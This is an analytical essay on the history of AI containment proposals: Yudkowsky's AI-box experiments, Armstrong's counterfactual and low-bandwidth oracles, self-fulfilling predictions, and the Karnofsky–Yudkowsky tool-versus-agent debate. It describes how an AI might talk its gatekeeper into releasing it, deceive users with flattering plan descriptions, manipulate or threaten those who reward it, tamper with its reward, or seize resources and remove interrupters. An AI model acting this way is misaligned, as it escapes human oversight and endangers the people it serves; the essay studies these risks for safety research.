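No superintelligent machine existed in 2002 to test confinement on, so Yudkowsky played the part of one in a private text chat with a "gatekeeper" who could release him or refuse. He did this twice, with Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. Both let him out, McFadzean after about four hours. Yudkowsky announced the results but kept the transcripts secret.

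These results refute the very strong claim that nobody firmly resolved to keep the machine in would release it after a text conversation. They are weak evidence of how often people would give in. Even if only 30 per cent of such gatekeepers would release the machine, two chosen at random would both do so 9 per cent of the time, and these two were not a random sample. They also had only a few dollars at stake. A person guarding a real machine would presumably be more careful, although a real superintelligence might be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

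The protocol that Yudkowsky published after the second test helps the player in the machine's role in some ways and hinders that player in others. The gatekeeper must keep talking for an agreed minimum time and must decide without a committee, which a real laboratory might well use. But only a voluntary release counts, so the player gets no credit for tricking the gatekeeper into something that would free a real AI.

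Michael Wiik doubted that such tests would prove anything, since the person playing the AI could lie, even about accepting the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper had the final say on violations and had to announce the release himself. This makes a false report less likely, but outsiders still don't know why the gatekeeper gave in. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret partly because he expected readers to decide that they would not have been convinced. He may well have been right, but secrecy also stops anyone from checking whether what worked in the game would work outside it. Hal Finney, who was surprised by the results, proposed a public conversation with the gatekeeper beforehand, which would have shown how committed the gatekeeper was without revealing the transcript. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right.

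### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong returned to oracles five years after the 2012 critique, this time to propose designs. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumed the worst about how easily people can be persuaded to release an oracle, which avoided having to estimate it. In the paper's model, the oracle chooses one output from a list, at least one output would eventually get it released, and release brings the maximum possible reward, so a sufficiently intelligent oracle will choose such an output.

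When an oracle was described only in English, critics could imagine it scheming while advocates imagined it content to answer questions. Once someone had written down its reward, both sides could work out which output would earn the most reward, then argue about whether the design's assumptions would hold in a real machine.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main design is the counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, an event they call an erasure. An automatic process then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. The reward is

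R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it had to predict, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting the value it really expects. A common choice is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

Suppose erasures happen once in a hundred questions. In the other 99 cases, a message that would persuade its readers to release the oracle gains the oracle nothing, because its episode has already ended with a reward of zero. In the hundredth case, nobody reads the message, and it scores badly as a forecast. An honest forecast also gains nothing in the 99 cases, but it gets the best expected score in the hundredth. Since nobody sees an erased answer, it can't change F in the only case where it is scored. The oracle therefore does best by reporting E(F |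 E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

They tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed profit between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If the forecast was public, the profit was 70 per cent of that number plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, if a company would make 6 with the forecast hidden and the network publicly predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. As intended, the network's error fell to zero when the forecast was hidden but not when it was public. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but the network was not rewarded for finding it.

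One drawback of the design is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody has its answer. For warnings, that is the description people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) notes that a forecast of a future danger should prove false once people read it and act to prevent the danger. Holtman's variant erases answers only in the model that the machine uses for planning, so its users never lose a real answer.

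The limits are tighter for other questions. An automatic process must be able to score the answer, and the machine must be unable to tamper with that process. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test the treatment even when an erasure hides the answer, because otherwise the answer can't be scored. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could then anticipate the second one's answer and its effect on readers, which would bring back the influence that the erasure removed. The same problem could arise if several organisations each run a counterfactual oracle without coordinating their erasures.

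The safety argument doesn't require the machine to have a reward as such. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the design would work with a simple sequence predictor instead. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it would, as long as it remained counterfactual.

### Limiting the length of the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a short list, which at the extreme is just yes and no. A longer list is acceptable if the designers can estimate the shortest message that could get the oracle released and keep every answer shorter than that.

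The oracle might have to name which of 11 companies' shares will do best over the next week. It would get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.8 for the third best and 0 for the worst. Each reward must depend only on the current answer, because an oracle that cared about later rewards could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers, and two oracles could do the same together. If five bits are safe, one oracle can choose among 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits, so two oracles could supply five each, but people would have to check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

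In 2019 Armstrong simulated a case in which a forecast of 2.5 represented tricking the humans and so always had zero error. A program that tried 101 possible forecasts found it and from then on output nothing else. A program that could output only 11 whole numbers never found it, because 2.5 was not one of them. The restricted design worked as intended, but Armstrong knew which answer was bad, and the makers of a real oracle would have to guess.

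Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers prevents escape better than it prevents harm, because people read the answers and an answer can change the event it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone announces it. The questions to avoid are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, which may take only a single word.

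### Answers that make themselves true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper reports a 10 per cent chance, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance is 10 per cent. If it reports 90 per cent, many of them withdraw their money, and the chance is 90 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate, so an instruction to be accurate doesn't determine which one the AI gives, and its choice affects how likely a run is.

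The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His definition, which *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes, concerns a false belief that leads people to make it true. The bank's case doesn't quite fit, because its forecaster need not believe anything false at any stage.

In 2019, Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a story about the "Predict-O-Matic", a machine trained only to predict well. The worry is that such training could favour predictions that bring themselves about, although nobody asked for that. Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that this would happen by default. The machine's model of the world might include a box that makes good predictions, but Maxwell thought the machine would need special code to treat that box as itself. He offered $100 for a good counterargument.

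One commenter replied that training keeps whatever predicts well, whether or not the machine recognises itself. If a machine's predictions affect the data later used to score it, a version that happens to give self-fulfilling answers will score well and be kept. The commenter agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the makers trained the machine only on data it could not affect and then froze it. Erasures serve much the same purpose in the counterfactual oracle. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes other routes to the same result. For instance, if a machine's model of the world includes another AI whose forecasts always come true, the machine might work out what that AI would forecast and give the same answer.

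Armstrong's simulation also counts against the idea that an oracle is safer if it is unaware of its own influence. One of his programs averaged the outcomes it had seen, without accounting for its effect on them. Two self-fulfilling forecasts were available, and in 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs the program settled on the one with by far the larger random error. In the other runs it got stuck at the lowest forecast allowed, which was always wrong by 3.

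Perdomo and colleagues gave the subject a general mathematical treatment in 2020. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they showed that predictions which inform decisions change the distribution they are meant to predict. Their theory distinguishes two standards for a good prediction. A performatively optimal prediction scores best once its own effects are included. A performatively stable prediction scores best in the world that results from announcing it, with that world held fixed. A machine has a reason to influence events if it aims for the optimal prediction, but not if it aims only for a stable one.

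The bank example shows how far apart these can be. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that when the newspaper announces a probability p, the real chance of a run becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). They score the forecast with a standard proper scoring rule, which is twice the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of the two announced probabilities. These assumptions give the following expected scores.

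| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

Three of these forecasts are exactly right, but announcing that a run is certain scores highest, even though that forecast is slightly wrong and very probably ruins the bank. This is because the scoring rule gives higher scores when the outcome is easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes the general point that pushing the world towards predictability can be very dangerous even when the forecast does not come exactly true. A counterfactual oracle would not do this, because it would forecast the chance of a run with no announcement. If that chance were 15 per cent, publishing the figure would bring the real chance to about 12 per cent.

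A better scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when there are two possible outcomes, a suitable rule can make the forecast as accurate as anyone likes, provided the forecast's effect on events has a known limit. Even then, the rule may reward one accurate forecast more than another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy. A good record wouldn't be enough reason to trust the machine either, since *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass demanding calibration tests and still have the worst possible expected loss.

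Competition between predictors may help. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a proposal for joint scoring rules, which score several predictors against each other. If one predictor's gain is always another's loss, none of them gains by making the world easier for all of them to predict.

The makers could also aim for stability by repeatedly retraining the machine on what happened after its last forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50 per cent leads to a real chance of 47.6 per cent, which becomes the next forecast, and later forecasts keep falling towards 10 per cent. A first forecast of 70 per cent leads to 71.8 per cent and eventually to about 90 per cent. This training gives the machine no incentive to favour a run, but whether one happens depends largely on the first forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a predictor only where there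 is a single self-fulfilling answer and it is desirable, which users would have to know before asking.

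## Tool AI and the demand for a specification, 2011 to 2016

Armstrong's oracles earn a reward for their answers, so he had to work out what else might earn that reward. Some years earlier, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had suggested that an advanced AI could work without a reward. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route, displays it, and leaves the driving to the user.

Karnofsky came to the subject through evaluating charities. GiveWell (2010) had acknowledged on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong giving opportunity. In May 2011 Karnofsky talked by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn was a major donor to the Institute, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also took part.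 The discussion continued by email until late June, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

### A map that doesn't drive

On the phone, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions couldn't just report them. Tallinn answered that the calculation might itself do harm, for example if the machine turned the whole planet into computing hardware to check its answer. Karnofsky replied by email that once people had worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers surpassed people at it almost overnight, without rewriting their own code. He argued that if people came to understand prediction equally well, they could program a computer to predict far better than any human, and it would still only calculate and report. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered".

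A day later Tallinn had found a weakness. Someone could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that would ask it for the best way to reach some goal and then carry out the answer. His example was a program that kept asking what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. But he worried more about a person using it to take over the world, and he didn't think research into machines' goals would do much to prevent that.

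Tallinn also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate AIs that maximise something from AIs that don't. An oracle might in effect be maximising the probability that its answer is true, and nearly every AI has parts that maximise some quantity. Karnofsky had heard this argument from the Institute's supporters many times and it had never made sense to him, except for programs built to rewrite themselves or collect their own data. He answered with a short program, which runs as follows:

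1. Read the user's request and build a utility function from it, meaning a rule that gives every outcome a number for how well it meets the request.
2. Take an action from a list of all possible actions, and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Use the utility function to give that outcome its number. If the number is the highest so far, remember the action as the leader.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list runs out.
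5. Report the leading action.

Suppose a user asks for the quickest way to the airport, and the program's list of options contains a train that takes 35 minutes, a taxi that takes 40 and a helicopter that takes 15. The program predicts the three times, scores the helicopter highest and reports it. If the user can't afford a helicopter, the answer doesn't fit what they meant, but they can see the mistake, add a budget to the request and get the train instead.

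Karnofsky expected that building the utility function would require only a human-level ability to understand what a speaker wants. He expected the prediction step to copy the way humans turn data into predictions and run it on better hardware. The report would break the action into parts and show the program's predictions for different times and conditions, much as a route map does. No line of the program would carry out the action or collect more data.

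Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him, and pointed out that only prediction had to exceed what people and computers could already do. Tallinn chose prediction. He later called it "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. His reason was that they had defined the system as an AGI, so anything a general intelligence might do could be going on inside that function. Karnofsky thought this was far-fetched. People estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and he saw no way for a formula that converts data into a prediction to interfere with the world.

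A formula of that kind is harmless while it runs, but Karnofsky had described what the function would achieve, not how. When people make a hard prediction, they choose what to think about next, look things up and try things out, so a copy of human prediction might include some of the goal-seeking that he wanted to leave out. Tallinn had proposed a test for any designer of a supposedly safe oracle, which was to say what the machine would do with a very hard mathematical question and which mechanism would keep its work from having harmful side effects. Karnofsky called this test reasonable for somebody worried that an oracle was unsafe, but he did not supply the mechanism.

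By June they were comparing probabilities. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's view as at least a 99 per cent chance that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. Tallinn gave this less than 10 per cent because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 per cent after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. He added that anyone can rephrase a prediction as a long list of conditions. Counting the conditions is of little use until people agree on how likely each one is. If each of the three has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, there is a 73 per cent chance that all three hold, but if each has a 45 per cent chance, that falls to 9 per cent.

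### An objection with money behind it

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. The Institute used "Friendly" AI to mean an AI whose goals fit reasonably well with what humans want. One of Karnofsky's main objections was that switching on a very powerful agent designed to be Friendly would lead to disaster with a probability above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design. Another was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

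He defined the difference between an agent and a tool with two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate results and other options that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose which step to write. *Tools versus agents*, a response on the same forum, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, but a person shown both plans by a tool would presumably choose the second.

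Karnofsky argued that a tool, unlike an oracle, has no wants and so no reason to trick anybody. He thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that people should expect the same of AGI until somebody explained why not. He also thought a tool could help its users study how to build a safe agent and test any proposed goal before giving it to one. He concluded that the Institute, by preparing to build agents, was encouraging something more dangerous than ordinary software development.

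The Institute had good reasons to answer at length. In 2009 its budget had been about $541,000, and it had lost about $119,000 to theft. GiveWell advised donors, many of whom had asked about the Institute, and Karnofsky wrote that he would probably try to raise money for the Institute if it changed his mind. If it could not answer him, he hoped its supporters would put their resources elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had read a draft and agreed that the Institute had not dealt with the tool argument clearly in writing. He expected the replies to total 50,000 words, including the 5,200 that Yudkowsky wrote on tools.

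### Four parts that nobody had explained

In June, Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He quoted Karnofsky's program and identified four "magical" parts, meaning parts whose workings nobody had yet described. The program would have to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to foresee an action's effects, find a good plan without examining every possible plan, and explain the plan to the user.

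Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to show that a planner can't loop through a list of every possible plan, as the program appears to do. The result of any sequence of turns is easy to predict exactly, but finding the shortest solution is still hard. There are 18 possible turns at each step, and so about 10^25 sequences of 20 turns. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 400 million years. Any real planner can examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so its answer will depend on which plans its search method tends to produce as well as on what the user asked for.

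He used the same puzzle against the idea of copying human prediction onto faster hardware. It took decades of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves, and no human brain does this unaided. A machine that improved on humanity's best solutions would therefore have to do original research and write its own code. One reader replied that automated theorem provers had produced results that humans had not, and that similar systems might make progress on such puzzles without anything like human research. That seems a fair reply about puzzles with fixed rules, but it doesn't show how a machine could plan in a world whose rules it must discover.

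Karnofsky's case for safety depends most on the tool's explanations, because the user is supposed to catch bad plans by reading them. If a chess computer advises moving a pawn and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. Yudkowsky expected users who had to take a dozen such answers on faith to demand that the program prefer plans they could understand. The program would then have to score how people respond to its explanations, which creates new ways for it to fail.

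### The cheapest cure

Yudkowsky used a simplified version of an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky used this to suggest what could go wrong if the program is scored on the accuracy of its predictions after it explains them to the user. If it is scored on the outcome instead, it may tell the user something false that leads them to bring about a high-scoring outcome. Some invented numbers show how both could happen. The last column uses the same scoring rule as the bank example.

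| What the tool tells the patient | Resulting chance of recovery | Expected score for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment works 7 times in 10 | 70% | 0.58 |
| Nothing will help | 0% | 1.00 |
| The treatment is certain to work | 75% | 0.50 |

The despairing message scores highest for accuracy because the patient who believes it gives up and dies. The falsely cheerful one scores highest for recovery because, in this example, it encourages a few more patients to finish a hard course of treatment. Neither score selects the honest answer. Yudkowsky added that a program scored on the user's happiness could raise its score by persuading people to take drugs.

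Karnofsky's program, however, compares treatments before it tells the patient anything, then prints the result by a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on how the patient will react. It would choose the despairing message only if it selected messages by their effects, and Karnofsky had specifically said that the reporting step would not maximise anything. His program could still misread the request and recommend suicide as a free cure, but the patient would see a bad recommendation and could ignore it. One reader said that vague or useless suggestions are a much smaller problem than the rapid end of all life.

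Yudkowsky's better argument was that a fixed procedure might not be able to explain a very advanced plan. An action has countless effects, and a useful report must select the ones that matter to the reader. In his example, two plans both rescue his grandmother from a burning house, but one destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't know people value music might leave this out, and one that lists every effect would never finish. He thought people probably choose their words by thinking about what the listener will understand. He allowed that a tool might manage without such reasoning, but expected this to be hard.

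Another reader proposed a way to keep the reasoning and remove the incentive to manipulate. The tool would plan as if its user always followed its recommendations, then show the plan to the real user. Tricking the imagined user would gain nothing, because a plain instruction would work just as well. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle later used a similar idea. Yudkowsky called the suggestion ingenious in a certain sense, but asked how the tool would report its reasons and whether anyone would check for systematic differences between the imagined user and the real one. He said he would never try to implement it literally.

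### AIXI and the neutral judge

These arguments kept returning to what the program was supposed to be. Yudkowsky wanted a formal specification instead of a description in English, where "just make suggestions" sounds safe because the listener imagines a helpful person making them. Once a design was clear enough, he promised, "I'll show a neutral judge how that math would go wrong". He wanted a neutral judge because designers who hear how their system would fail usually answer that they meant something else. Hibbard had given much the same answer in 2006, when he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a poor implementation.

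The exception he gave was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict the reward from each possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total. No real computer could carry out the calculation, but a critic can read the equation and see what AIXI would maximise. The reward signal reaches AIXI through its senses, so it may be open to wireheading, the tampering with reward that Hibbard had tried to prevent. AIXI also treats itself as outside the world it models, and Yudkowsky warned that it might therefore drop an anvil on its own head.

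According to Yudkowsky, Hutter's definition was so precise that Hutter realised, after talking with people from the Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and take over its reward button. A reader asked Hutter, who denied having said this. In his book, Hutter had warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. He also thought that AIXI would probably not tamper directly with its own reward, since doing so was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. This is a poor example of a critic proving a danger to the designer's satisfaction, but it still shows the value of a specification, because Hutter and Yudkowsky could disagree about a definite equation.

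Karnofsky accepted the challenge and used AIXI to describe a tool more exactly. His program would use Hutter's equation to compute the best policy, print it in readable form by a fixed procedure, and answer questions about its effects. It would contain no code to carry out the policy. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then implement the policy by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the program reliably produced good policies. He claimed that learning from such experiments was better than trying to complete a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI.

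Yudkowsky found two faults. First, AIXI can maximise only some function of what it senses, so nobody can tell it to bring about a state of the outside world, such as a cured patient. He said nobody knew how to remove this limit, even in a very simple simulated universe with unlimited computing power. Second, no fixed procedure could print AIXI's plans in plain language, because its predictions add together many programs, which may each represent the world differently, and its plans are sequences of raw outputs. Another reader thought he was exaggerating, because people could inspect the most heavily weighted programs or look at samples of the futures they predict. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know how to describe Karnofsky's tool formally either.

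Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI because it was precise, not because he thought it promising. He argued that programmers routinely overcame similar difficulties. Nobody could follow Google Maps by reading its raw calculations, he said, but its display makes the result clear. Yudkowsky answered that the winning entry in a competition to predict Netflix users' ratings had blended 107 algorithms, and that few people could say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good displays for explaining its recommendations. Neither produced evidence about those displays.

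Yudkowsky's standard is fair when someone asks the world to trust a machine, because the designer of a program that could do great harm should be able to say what it computes. It is less fair when applied to a sketch that Karnofsky had used to ask why the Institute assumed that AGI would be an agent. The offer was also hard to test, because any vague design would fail for its vagueness alone, and nobody had named a judge or agreed on what would count as showing that a design goes wrong.

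The Institute's own argument only partly met the standard. A critic can trace AIXI's danger from its equation, and other researchers had published formal work on the problem in 2011. But Carl Shulman, who had contributed to Yudkowsky's reply, acknowledged that nobody had proved what an AIXI-like system would do if built in the real world. The AGI that the Institute expected people to build had no equation. Karnofsky conceded in the discussion that he had provided little formal precision himself, but thought the burden of providing it lay with the Institute.

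Yudkowsky criticised Karnofsky for being confident about designs that nobody had written down, but he was confident about such designs too. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance, with 90 per cent confidence, that a carefully checked Friendly AI would fail. One could also ask how Yudkowsky knew that every tool design, once clarified, would fail in front of a judge. The cases differ somewhat, because Yudkowsky was talking about early attempts and Karnofsky about a finished design that many experts had examined. But flaws in earlier proposals don't show that every tool design must be flawed.

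### How much of the space is dangerous

The strongest complaint came from a reader who said Yudkowsky had answered a proposal about a vast range of possible tools by describing the dangers of a small part of that range. Google Maps doesn't model its user or try to influence anyone, so the disease example doesn't apply to it. Yudkowsky's argument about original research applies only to a machine that must outdo all of humanity. Another reader asked how anybody knew that the dangerous part was small, since every tool powerful enough to be interesting might secretly be an agent. The first reader answered that Yudkowsky needed to show this and hadn't.

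The complaint is logically sound, but Karnofsky had proposed a tool with general intelligence, which Google Maps lacks, as a third reader pointed out. The useful cases are machines between these two, powerful enough to do work that people can't but with no need to understand people.

One participant in the discussion described such a case, a machine that would take any mathematical function and find the input that maximizes it. Scientists could use it with existing models of the cell to design molecular machinery that keeps repairing damaged DNA. This removes two of Yudkowsky's four magical parts. The scientists write the function themselves and read the answer as a blueprint, so the machine need not interpret a request or explain itself in English. It also limits the world model to the part of biology that the scientists have already described. Finding good inputs would still be hard, and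 a flaw in the biological model could still produce a harmful design. But the machine would have no occasion to deceive anyone, and Yudkowsky's reply gives little reason to fear that it would.

### What the Institute conceded

Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the best approach. He also accepted that a machine that never modified itself would spare its designers one part of the problem, although he doubted that people could build a superhuman machine that way. The purpose of Karnofsky's proposal was to secure what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought a good deal about this gain but had not made much progress in describing it precisely.

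Yudkowsky did not accept that the Institute had been negligent. He wrote that many respected people had each proposed a solution to the dangers of AI that seemed obvious to them, and hardly any had proposed tools. A reader pointed out that few of those people had thought of Friendly AI either. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for a person's approval, since computers reallocate memory without it. There was a separate dispute over whether people would keep choosing tools when agents were available.

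In a further reply that summer, Muehlhauser said he understood why people thought the Institute intended only to build a self-improving agent. He said this was one of several approaches under consideration, and that comparing them, including tool AI, was the kind of work the Institute's experts would do. This weakened the charge that the Institute was committed to a dangerous plan. Karnofsky agreed that his criticisms had less force against an organisation with such a broad mission, but he wanted such an organisation to show stronger evidence of general competence. He still thought the Institute's approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development.

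### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had told Tallinn in 2011 that a persuasive argument could change his mind about the Institute's work, as could a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. The events of the next few years were closer to the second.

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell. Early that year he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would make the subject a major priority. That September, in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) briefly explained how his views had changed. He had originally wondered why so few experts worried about the goals of advanced AI, and had guessed that they had strong reasons not to. The difference between tools and agents had seemed to him a likely reason.

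Karnofsky's longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes how that guess turned out to be wrong. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI, and came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have a counterargument. He expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it received much favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researchers making an argument like his own about tools. Reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico strengthened his view that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

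This was good evidence about why the experts had been silent, but much weaker evidence about whether a tool would be safe, because people who had thought little about the risks would have had no reason to come up with the argument. Karnofsky drew roughly this distinction himself. He wrote that the argument's absence made him doubt its importance, and especially doubt that it explained the earlier lack of interest.

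Another of his reasons did concern the design. He had learned more about deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, and about reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made him think that an effective agent might be much easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its results, which he had assumed people would generally be able to do. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would be infeasible, though he didn't say it had no potential. He also said he thought better of the Institute, which had improved its operations, and of the wider community of donors and researchers who took its concerns seriously.

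Karnofsky did not list Yudkowsky's reply among his reasons, and he mentioned neither the disease example nor the demand for a specification. The exchange may still have had some influence. In 2012 Yudkowsky had told him that people could not understand most AI algorithms, and Karnofsky had answered that good displays usually solved the problem. In the Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky recalls having already recognised that transparency might be hard and that agents might be easier to build, but having thought both unlikely, and he links to the discussion under Yudkowsky's reply. He writes that progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning changed his mind about both.

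## Whether tools would stay tools, 2013 to 2019

Karnofsky's case for tools assumed that people who had a tool would keep using it as a tool. After his exchange with Yudkowsky, critics increasingly attacked that assumption. They could accept that a tool does no harm while a person reads its output and decides what to do, and still expect people to give it more and more control until it became an agent.

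### The best plan a tool can find

Armstrong's short argument in *Tools want to become agents* starts with someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using the money, energy and influence they control. They also control the tool, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets more intelligent. This may not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that has the side effect of copying the tool's software into an agent, or that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

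One reader replied that a system capable of planning this "already is an agent by definition". Armstrong answered that it could be listing plans in order of quality, with "use this software as an agent" at the top. He was right, since a route planner can rank a taxi above a train without calling the taxi. But his reply counts against the word "want" in his title, because a program that ranks plans has no preference about whether anyone follows them.

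Another example in the discussion was meant to show how a tool could still deceive people. It compares two descriptions of the same plan, which is to make the tool an agent and give it resources. One description is accurate, and the other promises everyone "a hug and a pony". If the tool ranks plans by their chance of success, it ranks the plan higher with the false description, because people who read the true one would stop the plan. The example works only if the tool scores the description along with the plan, which Karnofsky's program did not do.

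Some readers thought limited requests would solve the problem. One said that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't turn itself into an agent that never stops. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits how long it runs but not what the plan contains, and that anyone who could reliably specify a limited goal would have solved most of the safety problem. A reader wrote, "I believe I've done that every time I've used Google maps." That is fair for a program that can only choose routes, but Armstrong was discussing a tool that can consider any plan.

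Bostrom raised a related danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool facing a hard problem has to manage its own search for an answer, so it might plan to acquire more computers and remove anyone likely to interrupt it. Unlike Armstrong's tool, it might carry out this plan itself before reporting anything. In such a case, Bostrom thought it would be better to build an agent deliberately, because the programmers could more easily see which criteria determined its behaviour.

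The danger Bostrom raised and the false description are both faults in the tool, and a better design might remove them. But a tool that openly recommends being turned into an agent may have no fault, since the advice could be good for the person who asked. Whether that person follows it depends on what they would gain.

### People as the slowest part

Gwern's essay makes the economic claim that users will prefer systems that act on their own, because people slow a system down. It also makes the technical claim that being able to act makes a system more intelligent. The two claims require different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

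The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, the principle in computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Gwern applies it to financial trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole system more than twice as fast.

Human review can make a tool much slower than an agent. Suppose a tool proposes 600 decisions an hour and a person needs two minutes to review each one. That person can approve at most 30 an hour. If the tool were ten times as fast, it would propose 6,000 an hour, but one reviewer could still approve only 30, while an agent would carry out all 6,000. Reviewing every proposal would take 20 people for the original tool and 200 for the faster one.

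Review may still be worth the delay if it prevents expensive mistakes. Suppose that 90 per cent of the tool's proposals are good, that review raises this to 99 per cent, and that each good decision earns one unit of money. An agent acting without review makes 600 decisions an hour, and the reviewed tool makes 30. If each bad decision costs 5 units, the agent earns 600 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 5) = 240 units an hour and the tool earns 30 × (0.99 − 0.01 × 5), or about 28. If each bad decision costs 20 units, the agent loses 660 and the tool earns about 24. With these figures, the reviewed tool does better once a mistake costs more than about 8.5 units.

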